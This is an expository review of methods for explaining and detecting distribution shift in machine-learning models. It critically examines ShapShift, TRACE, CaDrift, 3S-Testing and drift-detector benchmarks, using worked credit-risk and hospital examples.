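Suppose the bank uses a small tree that predicts a risk of 4% for applicants over 65, 9% for younger applicants with low debt, and 14% for younger applicants with high debt. The share of applicants over 65 rises from 10% to 50%, and the share of younger applicants who have high debt rises from 20% to 40%. The average prediction falls from 9.4% to 7.5%.

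Changing the age mix alone would have lowered the average by 2.4 points. Changing it after the debt change would have lowered the average by 2.8 points. The Shapley value for age is the mean of these two effects, −2.6 points. The same calculation gives +0.7 for debt among the young, and the two values add up to the total fall of 1.9 points.

This explanation is much more informative than "age and debt shifted". But it would be the same whether the older applicants really defaulted at 4% or 9%, so the bank can't use it to tell whether the lower average is a mistake.

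For a forest of many trees, ShapShift picks the tree that leaves the smallest part of the change unexplained. For a neural network, it grows a tree to explain the change. Bewley and colleagues tested it on 250 shifts between US states and years in census data. The unexplained part averaged less than 6% of the change for every type of model.

A change can have more than one complete explanation. Two trees that split on different but correlated features could each account for nearly all of it, yet imply different causes.

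The reported faithfulness is also limited evidence for the method. Bewley and colleagues reweighted the data so that one subgroup had its new share, measured the effect on the average prediction, and correlated these effects with the Shapley values. The median correlation was above 0.998, but the Shapley values are themselves averages of the effects of changing those shares, so a correlation close to 1 mostly confirms that the calculation is right. Two rival methods based on optimal transport scored 0.875 and 0.755, but in different and probably harder tests that moved data points or replaced feature values.

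### When the bank replaces its model

Retraining on the new applicants can make a model worse for the old ones. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) bounds this change in risk on the original population by a sum of terms for overfitting in the old and new models, the difference between the two models, and the shift in the inputs. None of the terms refers to an individual feature, so TRACE can at most show the bank which part of the process to examine.

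For ranking updates, they simplify the bound to

$$\text{score} = M + c\,L\,W.$$

$M$ is the average distance between the two models' outputs on the new data, $L$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the inputs, $W$ is the distance between the old and new inputs, and $c$ puts the two parts on a common scale.

The synthetic tests use two datasets of two-dimensional points. In one, two round clusters rotate and move; in the other, two interlocking crescents twist. The score's rank correlation with the true change in risk was 0.984 for the clusters. For the crescents, it was 0.818 with optimal transport as the shift measure and 0.758 with MMD.

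High correlations like these are easy to get when a test varies the severity of the shift, because moving the points farther increases both the distance between the datasets and the damage. Anjidani and colleagues give much the same reason. The full bound is also far larger than the change in risk it bounds. For the strongest cluster shift they list, the true change was 0.71 and the bound was 32.7.

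The same results are a useful check on the attribution, because here the designer knows the cause:

| Distance the clusters moved | True change in risk | Model-change term | Input-shift term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.0003 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 32.68 | 0.0047 |

These two runs used the same number of training rows and differed only in how far the inputs shifted, yet nearly all of the increase appears under model change. The new model differs from the old one because it learned from shifted data. An engineer who used the table to diagnose the problem would look for a fault in the training procedure, although the cause was in the data.

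TRACE looks more useful as a filter for bad updates. Across 20 candidate updates of an image classifier, its score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the harm. The paper reports −0.87 for a baseline that uses only the model's confidence, but that baseline also has an AUROC of 0.98 for spotting harmful updates, so the minus sign probably comes from how the paper oriented the score. If so, the correlations to compare are 0.94 and 0.87. The distance between the datasets hardly varied among the candidates, so TRACE's score in this test in effect measured only the difference between the models' outputs.

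### Different criteria, different winners

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) compare methods that attribute uncertainty to features. Each method explains the prediction from each of many dropout passes, then measures how much each feature's attribution varies between passes. The results below are for a neural network that predicts wine quality from 11 features. Integrated Gradients uses the network's gradients, while the versions of SHAP and LIME tested here rely on random sampling.

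| Criterion | Better if | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty left as top features are replaced | low | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Same ranking when repeated | high | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Change after a small change to the input | low | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Spread of the attribution over features | low | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Rise in rank when a feature moves to an extreme value | high | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |

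SHAP is by far the most stable method when the input changes slightly, but repeating it on the same input gives an unrelated ranking. Schiller and colleagues find its stability surprising, but the fourth row suggests an explanation. With 11 features, the largest possible spread is $\ln 11 = 2.40$, and SHAP reaches 2.38, so it must give almost the same value to every feature. These values hardly change with the input, and their ranking is mostly chance. A method that gave every feature exactly the same value would get a perfect stability score without identifying any of the features responsible.

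Schiller and colleagues included the two sampling methods because theory predicts that they will fail in this set-up, where random variation in the explanation looks like uncertainty in the model. These results therefore don't show how well Shapley values work in general. Mougan and Nielsen's approach differs because it explains a separate model of the uncertainty.

The last criterion also needs care. It moves one feature to four standard deviations above its mean and rewards a method for ranking that feature higher. If the network ignores the feature, a faithful method should leave it at the bottom and would lose points for doing so. Schiller and colleagues have another criterion meant to capture the same quality, but its scores were almost uncorrelated with the scores from this one.

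### When is there a true attribution?

Synthetic data can supply a right answer, but what the designer has to control depends on the question. Choosing the shift is enough to know which feature moved. Schiller and colleagues describe a test by Brown and Talbert in which two features stay within strict bounds during training. A test row then has a feature outside its bounds, and the score is the share of such rows in which that feature gets the highest attribution.

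To know which feature moved the predictions, the designer must also know the model. It's safer to write the model by hand, because a fitted model may not follow the rule that generated the data. In the three-feature test, for example, $X_3$ got a small coefficient by chance. To know a feature's share of the error, the designer also needs the rule that generates the outcomes.

Even when we know the formula completely, each feature's contribution can depend on which baseline we choose. For the 60-year-old applicant with a debt share of 0.4, age contributes −4 points and debt +2 when the baseline is the average applicant. When the baseline is a typical 60-year-old, whose debt share is 0.2, the same applicant's age contributes nothing and debt contributes +4.

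Correlated features create a similar choice for shifts. Suppose the average age rises by 10 years, and the average debt falls by 0.05 because older people owe less. The average prediction drops by 3 points.

| Description of the shift | Due to age | Due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Each column moved on its own | −2 | −1 |
| Ages changed, and debts at each age stayed the same | −3 | 0 |
| Debts changed, and so did ages at each level of debt | −1.5 | −1.5 |

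All three rows are arithmetically correct. The middle row matches what happened in this story, but you couldn't tell that from the data alone. ShapShift would give something like the middle row if its tree split on age first, and something like the last row if it split on debt first. A benchmark that accepts only one row would mark a method wrong for using another convention.

Shifts in several features can also raise the error jointly. Suppose all three features in the three-feature test move up by five standard deviations and the designer keeps the old outcomes. The mean squared error rises by 22.5. Moving $X_1$ alone would add 10, and moving $X_2$ alone would add 2.5. The remaining 10 arises because both shifts move the prediction in the same direction. Shapley values split that part equally, which gives 15 for $X_1$ and 7.5 for $X_2$. If an analyst instead measures how much the error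 falls when one feature returns to its old values, the figures are 20 for $X_1$ and 12.5 for $X_2$.

Under each of these rules, $X_3$ gets almost nothing and $X_1$ gets more than $X_2$. A benchmark can fairly penalise a method for reversing that order, but not for giving 20 where the designer expected 15.

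## How closely do synthetic shifts resemble real ones?

The designer of a synthetic dataset writes the rule that generates it, and so knows which feature shifted and how much harm the shift did. Real data, such as a bank's, doesn't come from a known rule. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) notes that drift detection experiments almost always use synthetic streams because it is known when the changes occur, but that these streams may not reliably represent real data.

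Researchers can mean different things when they call a shift realistic. If a designer adds 10 years to every applicant's age, some individual records look odd, such as a 75-year-old with a student loan application. If the designer resamples real applicants instead, every record is plausible, but the mixture may not be. For example, a bank would never receive a batch made up entirely of self-employed 25-year-olds. Shuffling a year's applications keeps every record and the year's overall mixture but makes the timing unrealistic by removing any rush before Christmas. A bank that only wants to choose between two monitors may not need any of these kinds of realism, as long as the monitor that does better on the synthetic data also does better on the bank's own applicants.

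### Which shifts occur in real tables?

Most controlled tests of label-free monitors change $P(X)$ and keep $P(Y|X)$ fixed. Two 2023 benchmarks of natural shifts in tabular data suggested that this is the wrong emphasis. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong described WhyShift and found that changes in $P(Y|X)$ were the most common shifts across the five datasets they studied. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* found a strong relation between the loss of accuracy and changes in the distribution of labels. The two results are compatible, because a label shift usually changes $P(Y|X)$ as well.

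If these datasets are typical, a benchmark with only covariate shifts tests label-free monitors on just the part of the problem they might be able to solve.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) examines why $P(Y|X)$ changes, using the example of a treatment that doctors prescribe more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If severity isn't recorded, a change in the share of severe cases alters the observed relation between treatment and recovery, even though the treatment works as before.

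Suppose doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and treatment raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Then 58% of treated patients recover when half of all patients are severely ill, and 78% recover when a tenth are. A model whose only input is whether a patient was treated therefore faces a concept shift when the share of severe cases changes, although nothing about the disease or the drug has changed. The same thing happens in the bank example, where the two regions have different default rates.

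Real shifts can also change which values are recorded. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and applied them to weekend admissions. Staff choose which of 21 laboratory tests to order, and when, partly based on how ill they think the patient is. Models that ignored these choices predicted worse and also transferred worse to weekend admissions. Cheng and colleagues' removal benchmark removes the same columns from every row, so it can't reproduce missing values that depend on the patient.

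### Shifts that follow a causal graph

One way to get plausible joint changes is to generate the features from each other. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *CaDrift*, published a generator that does this:

1. Draw a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The outcome is one of its nodes.
2. Draw the features without causes from normal or uniform distributions.
3. Compute every other node from its causes, using a function such as a small neural network, and add noise.
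4. At a chosen time, change one part of this system.

For the bank, the graph might have arrows from age to debt and from both to default. If the designer raises the average age, debt falls accordingly and the generator recomputes the defaults. The graph therefore determines whether related features change too and whether the old outcomes are kept, which the designer would otherwise decide by hand.

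The part that changes determines the type of shift:

| Part that changes | Example | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded feature without causes (exogenous drift) | Applicants are older | changes | stays |
| How a feature depends on its causes (endogenous drift) | Older people start to borrow more | changes | stays, if the form records every direct cause of default |
| A hidden common cause (confounder drift) | The riskier region's share grows | usually changes | usually changes |
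| How the outcome depends on its causes (target drift) | Recession | stays, if no feature is an effect of default | changes |
| The arrows themselves (structural drift) | A new tax starts to affect defaults | depends | depends |

Barboza and colleagues classify endogenous drift as concept shift, which seems too broad. They prove that the distribution of the outcome given all its direct causes stays the same, so the drift is only a covariate shift for a model that receives all of those causes and no effects of the outcome.

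CaDrift can also force a feature to take a random value regardless of its causes, to imitate events such as equipment failures. The forced value affects everything downstream, including the outcome. This is realistic for a pump that stops, but not for a broken sensor, because a wrong reading doesn't change what happens to the machine.

Barboza and colleagues tested whether the types of drift look different in the data by generating streams of 20,000 rows with a new shift every 2,000. They measured changes in $P(X)$ with MMD. For $P(Y|X)$, they fitted a logistic regression in each window and compared its predictions with those of a regression fitted before the shift. The second measure also rose after exogenous drift, even though the true $P(Y|X)$ stays the same, probably because the classes had curved boundaries. A logistic regression fits a straight boundary, and the best straight boundary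 depends on where the data lie. Oda's false signal from a weak classifier had a similar cause.

In one of the three graphs, some features were effects of the outcome, as symptoms are effects of a disease. Target drift hardly reduced accuracy there because the classifier relied on these features, but accuracy fell sharply when the designers cut the arrow from the outcome to one of them. Simpler generators would miss this difference, which could also appear in a diagnostic model that works from symptoms.

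However, a graph-based benchmark may make some models look better than they would on real data. CALD monitors TabPFN and TabICL, which were trained on synthetic tables generated by causal graphs. Streams from CaDrift probably resemble that training data more than a bank's records do.

### Timing and the ELEC2 comparison

Many older generators draw each row independently, whereas consecutive rows in a real stream are often alike. CaDrift therefore carries some of the noise over from one row to the next:

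$$U_t = \rho\,U_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

It also smooths the features without causes and can add a regular cycle to any feature.

Correlation between rows over time can cause false alarms even when nothing shifts. Suppose a feature follows the formula above with $\rho = 0.6$. The variance of its average over a long window is then about four times what it would be with independent rows, so 200 rows are worth only about 50. A test of the average that assumes independence, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, raises false alarms about 33% of the time on this feature, while a benchmark with independent rows would show a rate near 5%.

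Barboza and colleagues compared CaDrift's output with ELEC2, a half-hourly record of an Australian electricity market. The task in ELEC2 is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. They used the first half of the dataset (22,656 rows) to infer a causal graph and to train a small neural network for each feature that has causes in the graph. They wrote the formulas for the day of the week and the time of day by hand, and set $\rho$ to 0.6.

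An automatic search for cycles found a clear one only in the time of day, which repeats every 48 rows by definition. Many other features have cycles in the real data, but their generated versions do not follow them. The noise can't supply the missing cycles because, with $\rho = 0.6$, its correlation with earlier noise falls to 0.08 after two and a half hours and to almost zero after a day.

Barboza and colleagues also compared the streams in windows of 200 rows. One curve shows the MMD between each real window and the first real window, and another shows the MMD between each real window and the generated window for the same period. Both curves peak at similar times. Barboza and colleagues take this as a sign that CaDrift reproduces the real dynamics, but it seems to suggest that the generated stream did not move with the real one. If it had, the distance between them would have stayed small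 throughout, instead of peaking when the real data were farthest from their starting point.

Some of the peaks may come from how the data is divided into windows. A window of 200 half-hours covers just over four days, so one can run from Monday to Thursday and another can include the whole weekend. Barboza and colleagues cite work by Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, who showed that the way an analyst divides a stream can produce apparent drift.

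In a separate experiment, Barboza and colleagues tested whether the generated rows are useful for training by giving some to three learners before the learners started on the real stream. The table shows accuracy over the next 500 real rows when labels arrive immediately, and over the next 100 when each label arrives 100 rows late.

| Learner | At once, no generated rows | At once, 10,000 generated | Late, no generated rows | Late, 10,000 generated |
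|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | 80.2% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 74.4% |
| IncA-DES | 78.4% | 81.7% | 71.8% | 61.0% |
| TabPFN | 80.1% | 85.8% | 68.3% | 65.3% |

The generated rows helped all three learners when labels arrived immediately, so they must capture something true about the market, but they hurt two of the three when labels arrived late. Barboza and colleagues suggest that the learners relied on an outdated relation for too long. An accuracy measured on 100 rows has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the smaller differences on the right may be due to chance, but IncA-DES's fall of almost 11 points probably isn't.

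### Test sets from a fitted generator

van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, start from real records and don't need a graph. Their method, 3S-Testing, trains a generative network called CTGAN on the available test data. To simulate an older population, an analyst draws ages from the new distribution, and the network fills in the other columns, including the outcome, for someone of that age. The analyst then measures the model's accuracy on the generated people.

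The method assumes that only the distribution of the chosen columns changes and that everything else keeps the same relation to them. If age is the chosen column, 60-year-olds in the new population must have the same distribution of debts and defaults as 60-year-olds in the old one.

To test it, van Breugel and colleagues shifted one feature at a time in five datasets. They measured the true accuracy after each shift by resampling a much larger set of real rows to match the feature's new distribution. The table gives the average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

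| Dataset | Generated rows | Constant added to the feature | Resampling the small test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 2.6 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Support (hospital patients) | 2.0 | 19.3 | 25.1 |
| Bank | 5.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Drug use | 5.6 | 18.5 | 20.1 |
| SEER (cancer patients) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

The middle column is the most relevant for synthetic benchmarks, because many of them move a feature by a constant. On three of the five datasets, doing this gave an accuracy estimate more than 18 points away from the model's accuracy under a shift in which the dataset's other columns change with the feature. But the comparison favours 3S-Testing, because the method assumes that the other columns keep their relation to the shifted feature, and resampling whole rows on one feature preserves that relation. The table therefore measures how well the network fits the data, not whether such shifts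 happen.

In a harder test, van Breugel and colleagues trained seven models on American cancer patients and estimated the models' accuracy on British ones. They did this with synthetic patients, generated using the British distributions of up to four features. Averaged over the seven models, the synthetic estimates were off by about 2 points, compared with 24 for the American test set and 18 to 23 for three specialised methods that had all the British inputs but no labels. The synthetic estimates also ranked the models correctly.

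Two details weaken this result. When van Breugel and colleagues used only the patients' age, the estimates were poor, because patients of the same age differed between the countries in other ways. The estimates improved as the team added a blood marker, the treatment and the stage of the cancer. The team had also balanced both datasets so that half of the patients in each had died, although 94% of patients in the full American dataset survived. This removed any difference in death rates between the countries, and TableShift's results suggest that such a difference can matter a lot.

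#### Errors from the generator

The appendix to *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* shows that a fitted generator can give a badly wrong estimate of a model's accuracy. It compares three types of generator on racial groups in the Adult data. CTGAN, the best of the three, was off by only 0.28 points for the largest group but by 17.64 points for the second-largest, which makes up 9% of the data.

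The test set had about 2,100 people, so this group had about 190. If the model is right for 80% of them, counting its errors would typically give an accuracy estimate off by 2 or 3 percentage points. The real data would have given a much better estimate here than the generated data.

Van Breugel and colleagues propose training several generators and measuring how much their estimates differ, to warn analysts about such errors. This may miss errors that all the generators share, just as straight lines fitted to bootstrap samples can be nearly identical even when the true relationship is curved. CTGAN's error for this group varied by only 0.29 points between runs, so several generators would probably produce the same wrong estimate.

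General measures of similarity can also miss large errors. The MMD from real data rose only from 0.0014 with CTGAN to 0.0034 with a normalising flow, while the error for the largest group rose from 0.28 to 16.25 points.

If the reference data are real and the new data are generated, a monitor that uses a classifier two-sample test can detect the generator's mistakes and raise an alarm even when there is no shift. The unshifted control batches should therefore come from the same generator as the shifted ones.

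### Monitors in hospitals

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a large, well-documented shift in hospital data. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Support Tool* followed a model for detecting signs of the disease in chest X-rays at 12 American hospitals. In its first week, in November 2020, 20.4% of the X-rays (139 of 683) came from patients who had COVID-19. Between January and mid-March 2021, the share was 4.8% (258 of 5,335).

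The selection of patients also changed between the two samples, so this may not be a pure label shift. The first sample includes every adult X-ray from emergency and inpatient care, except those from patients already known to have COVID-19. The second includes only X-rays that triggered the hospital's decision-support system. The two percentages alone are not enough to determine how much of the fall came from the epidemic.

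Suppose it all did, and that the model detects 70% of COVID-19 cases and correctly clears 80% of other patients in both periods. (These two rates are invented for the example.)

| | November | January to March |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with COVID-19 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| X-rays the model flags | 30% | 22% |
| Flagged patients who have COVID-19 | 47% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 78.0% | 79.5% |

Accuracy rises slightly, but the model's flags become far less reliable. An alarm from the shift monitor would be false for a hospital that cares about accuracy, but very useful to a doctor who acts on each flag.

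*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a monitor for this kind of model. For each finding, the monitor adds up the differences between the model's actual and expected outputs over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It adjusts only for patients' age and sex, so other changes in the mix of patients can trigger it, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. In the example, the fall in flagged X-rays from 30% to 22% could count as "under-finding", even though the model still detects the same share of cases.

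FAMOS also illustrates why field evidence is scarce. The system deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days. At one of the study's sites, researchers extracted the data too late, so they could report input and output monitoring for only one site.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested drift detectors on synthetic shifts and on a natural one, the appearance of COVID-19 in X-rays. Detection depended heavily on sample size, so a monitor that does well on large synthetic samples may be of little use to a small clinic.

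### Do the rankings carry over?

Mougan and colleagues scored eight monitors on both synthetic and census data. When the model uses boosted trees, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.24. It rises to about 0.87 without the KS test on the inputs, which could not detect the synthetic shift, so the synthetic ranking was a decent guide to how the other seven monitors ranked on census data.

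CALD's synthetic test was similarly incomplete. It moved points along a straight boundary, but the harmless shifts that triggered CALD's false alarms on hospital and bank data had more complicated causes.

Rankings also vary with the type and speed of a shift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) ranked detectors by how accurately they detect changes in a stream. SEED and STEPD were among the top three in most scenarios, but several others did well only under specific conditions. Most detectors performed better on abrupt shifts than on gradual ones. A bank whose customers change slowly could therefore choose the wrong detector if it relied on a benchmark with only abrupt shifts.

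The choice of real data also affects how it compares with synthetic data. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) tests ten detectors on 16 datasets, some synthetic and others from INSECTS, a real collection with annotated drift points. The benchmark keeps streams that have long periods without change or shifts that barely affect performance. Removing them would make the remaining data more like a synthetic test, and detectors might then rank similarly on real and synthetic data only because of that selection.

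### Why simple tests are still useful

Failures are hard to explain on realistic data. When CALD raises an alarm on nearly every batch of bank customers, the cause could be any of the input features, the economy or the model's internal features. In the three-feature test, the bootstrap's failure has only one possible cause, and a short calculation is enough to check it.

A failure on easy data is also hard to excuse. *What Changed?* (2026) tested drift detectors on very simple streams of 20,000 rows with at most one change, halfway through. Some detectors, such as DDM and ADWIN, monitor the model's errors as labels arrive. The study tried to adjust each one until it raised no false alarms on streams without a change, then tested it on new streams.

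DDM and its variant EDDM raised false alarms at every setting the study tried. Another detector, Page-Hinkley, avoided them only with a threshold so high that it missed every change in one of the two concept-shift streams. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in the same stream. Zero false alarms is a strict requirement, and other settings might have worked. But real streams also have cycles and correlated rows, which usually make false alarms harder to avoid.

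Even in simple data, though, shifts need careful labelling. All the adjusted detectors that monitor errors also raised alarms on a pure covariate shift, and *What Changed?* counts these as mistakes because retraining is the wrong response when the relation hasn't changed. The model was a logistic regression that keeps learning as labels arrive. If the shift moved the data to a region where the model predicted badly, its errors did rise, and the alarms correctly detected that harm.
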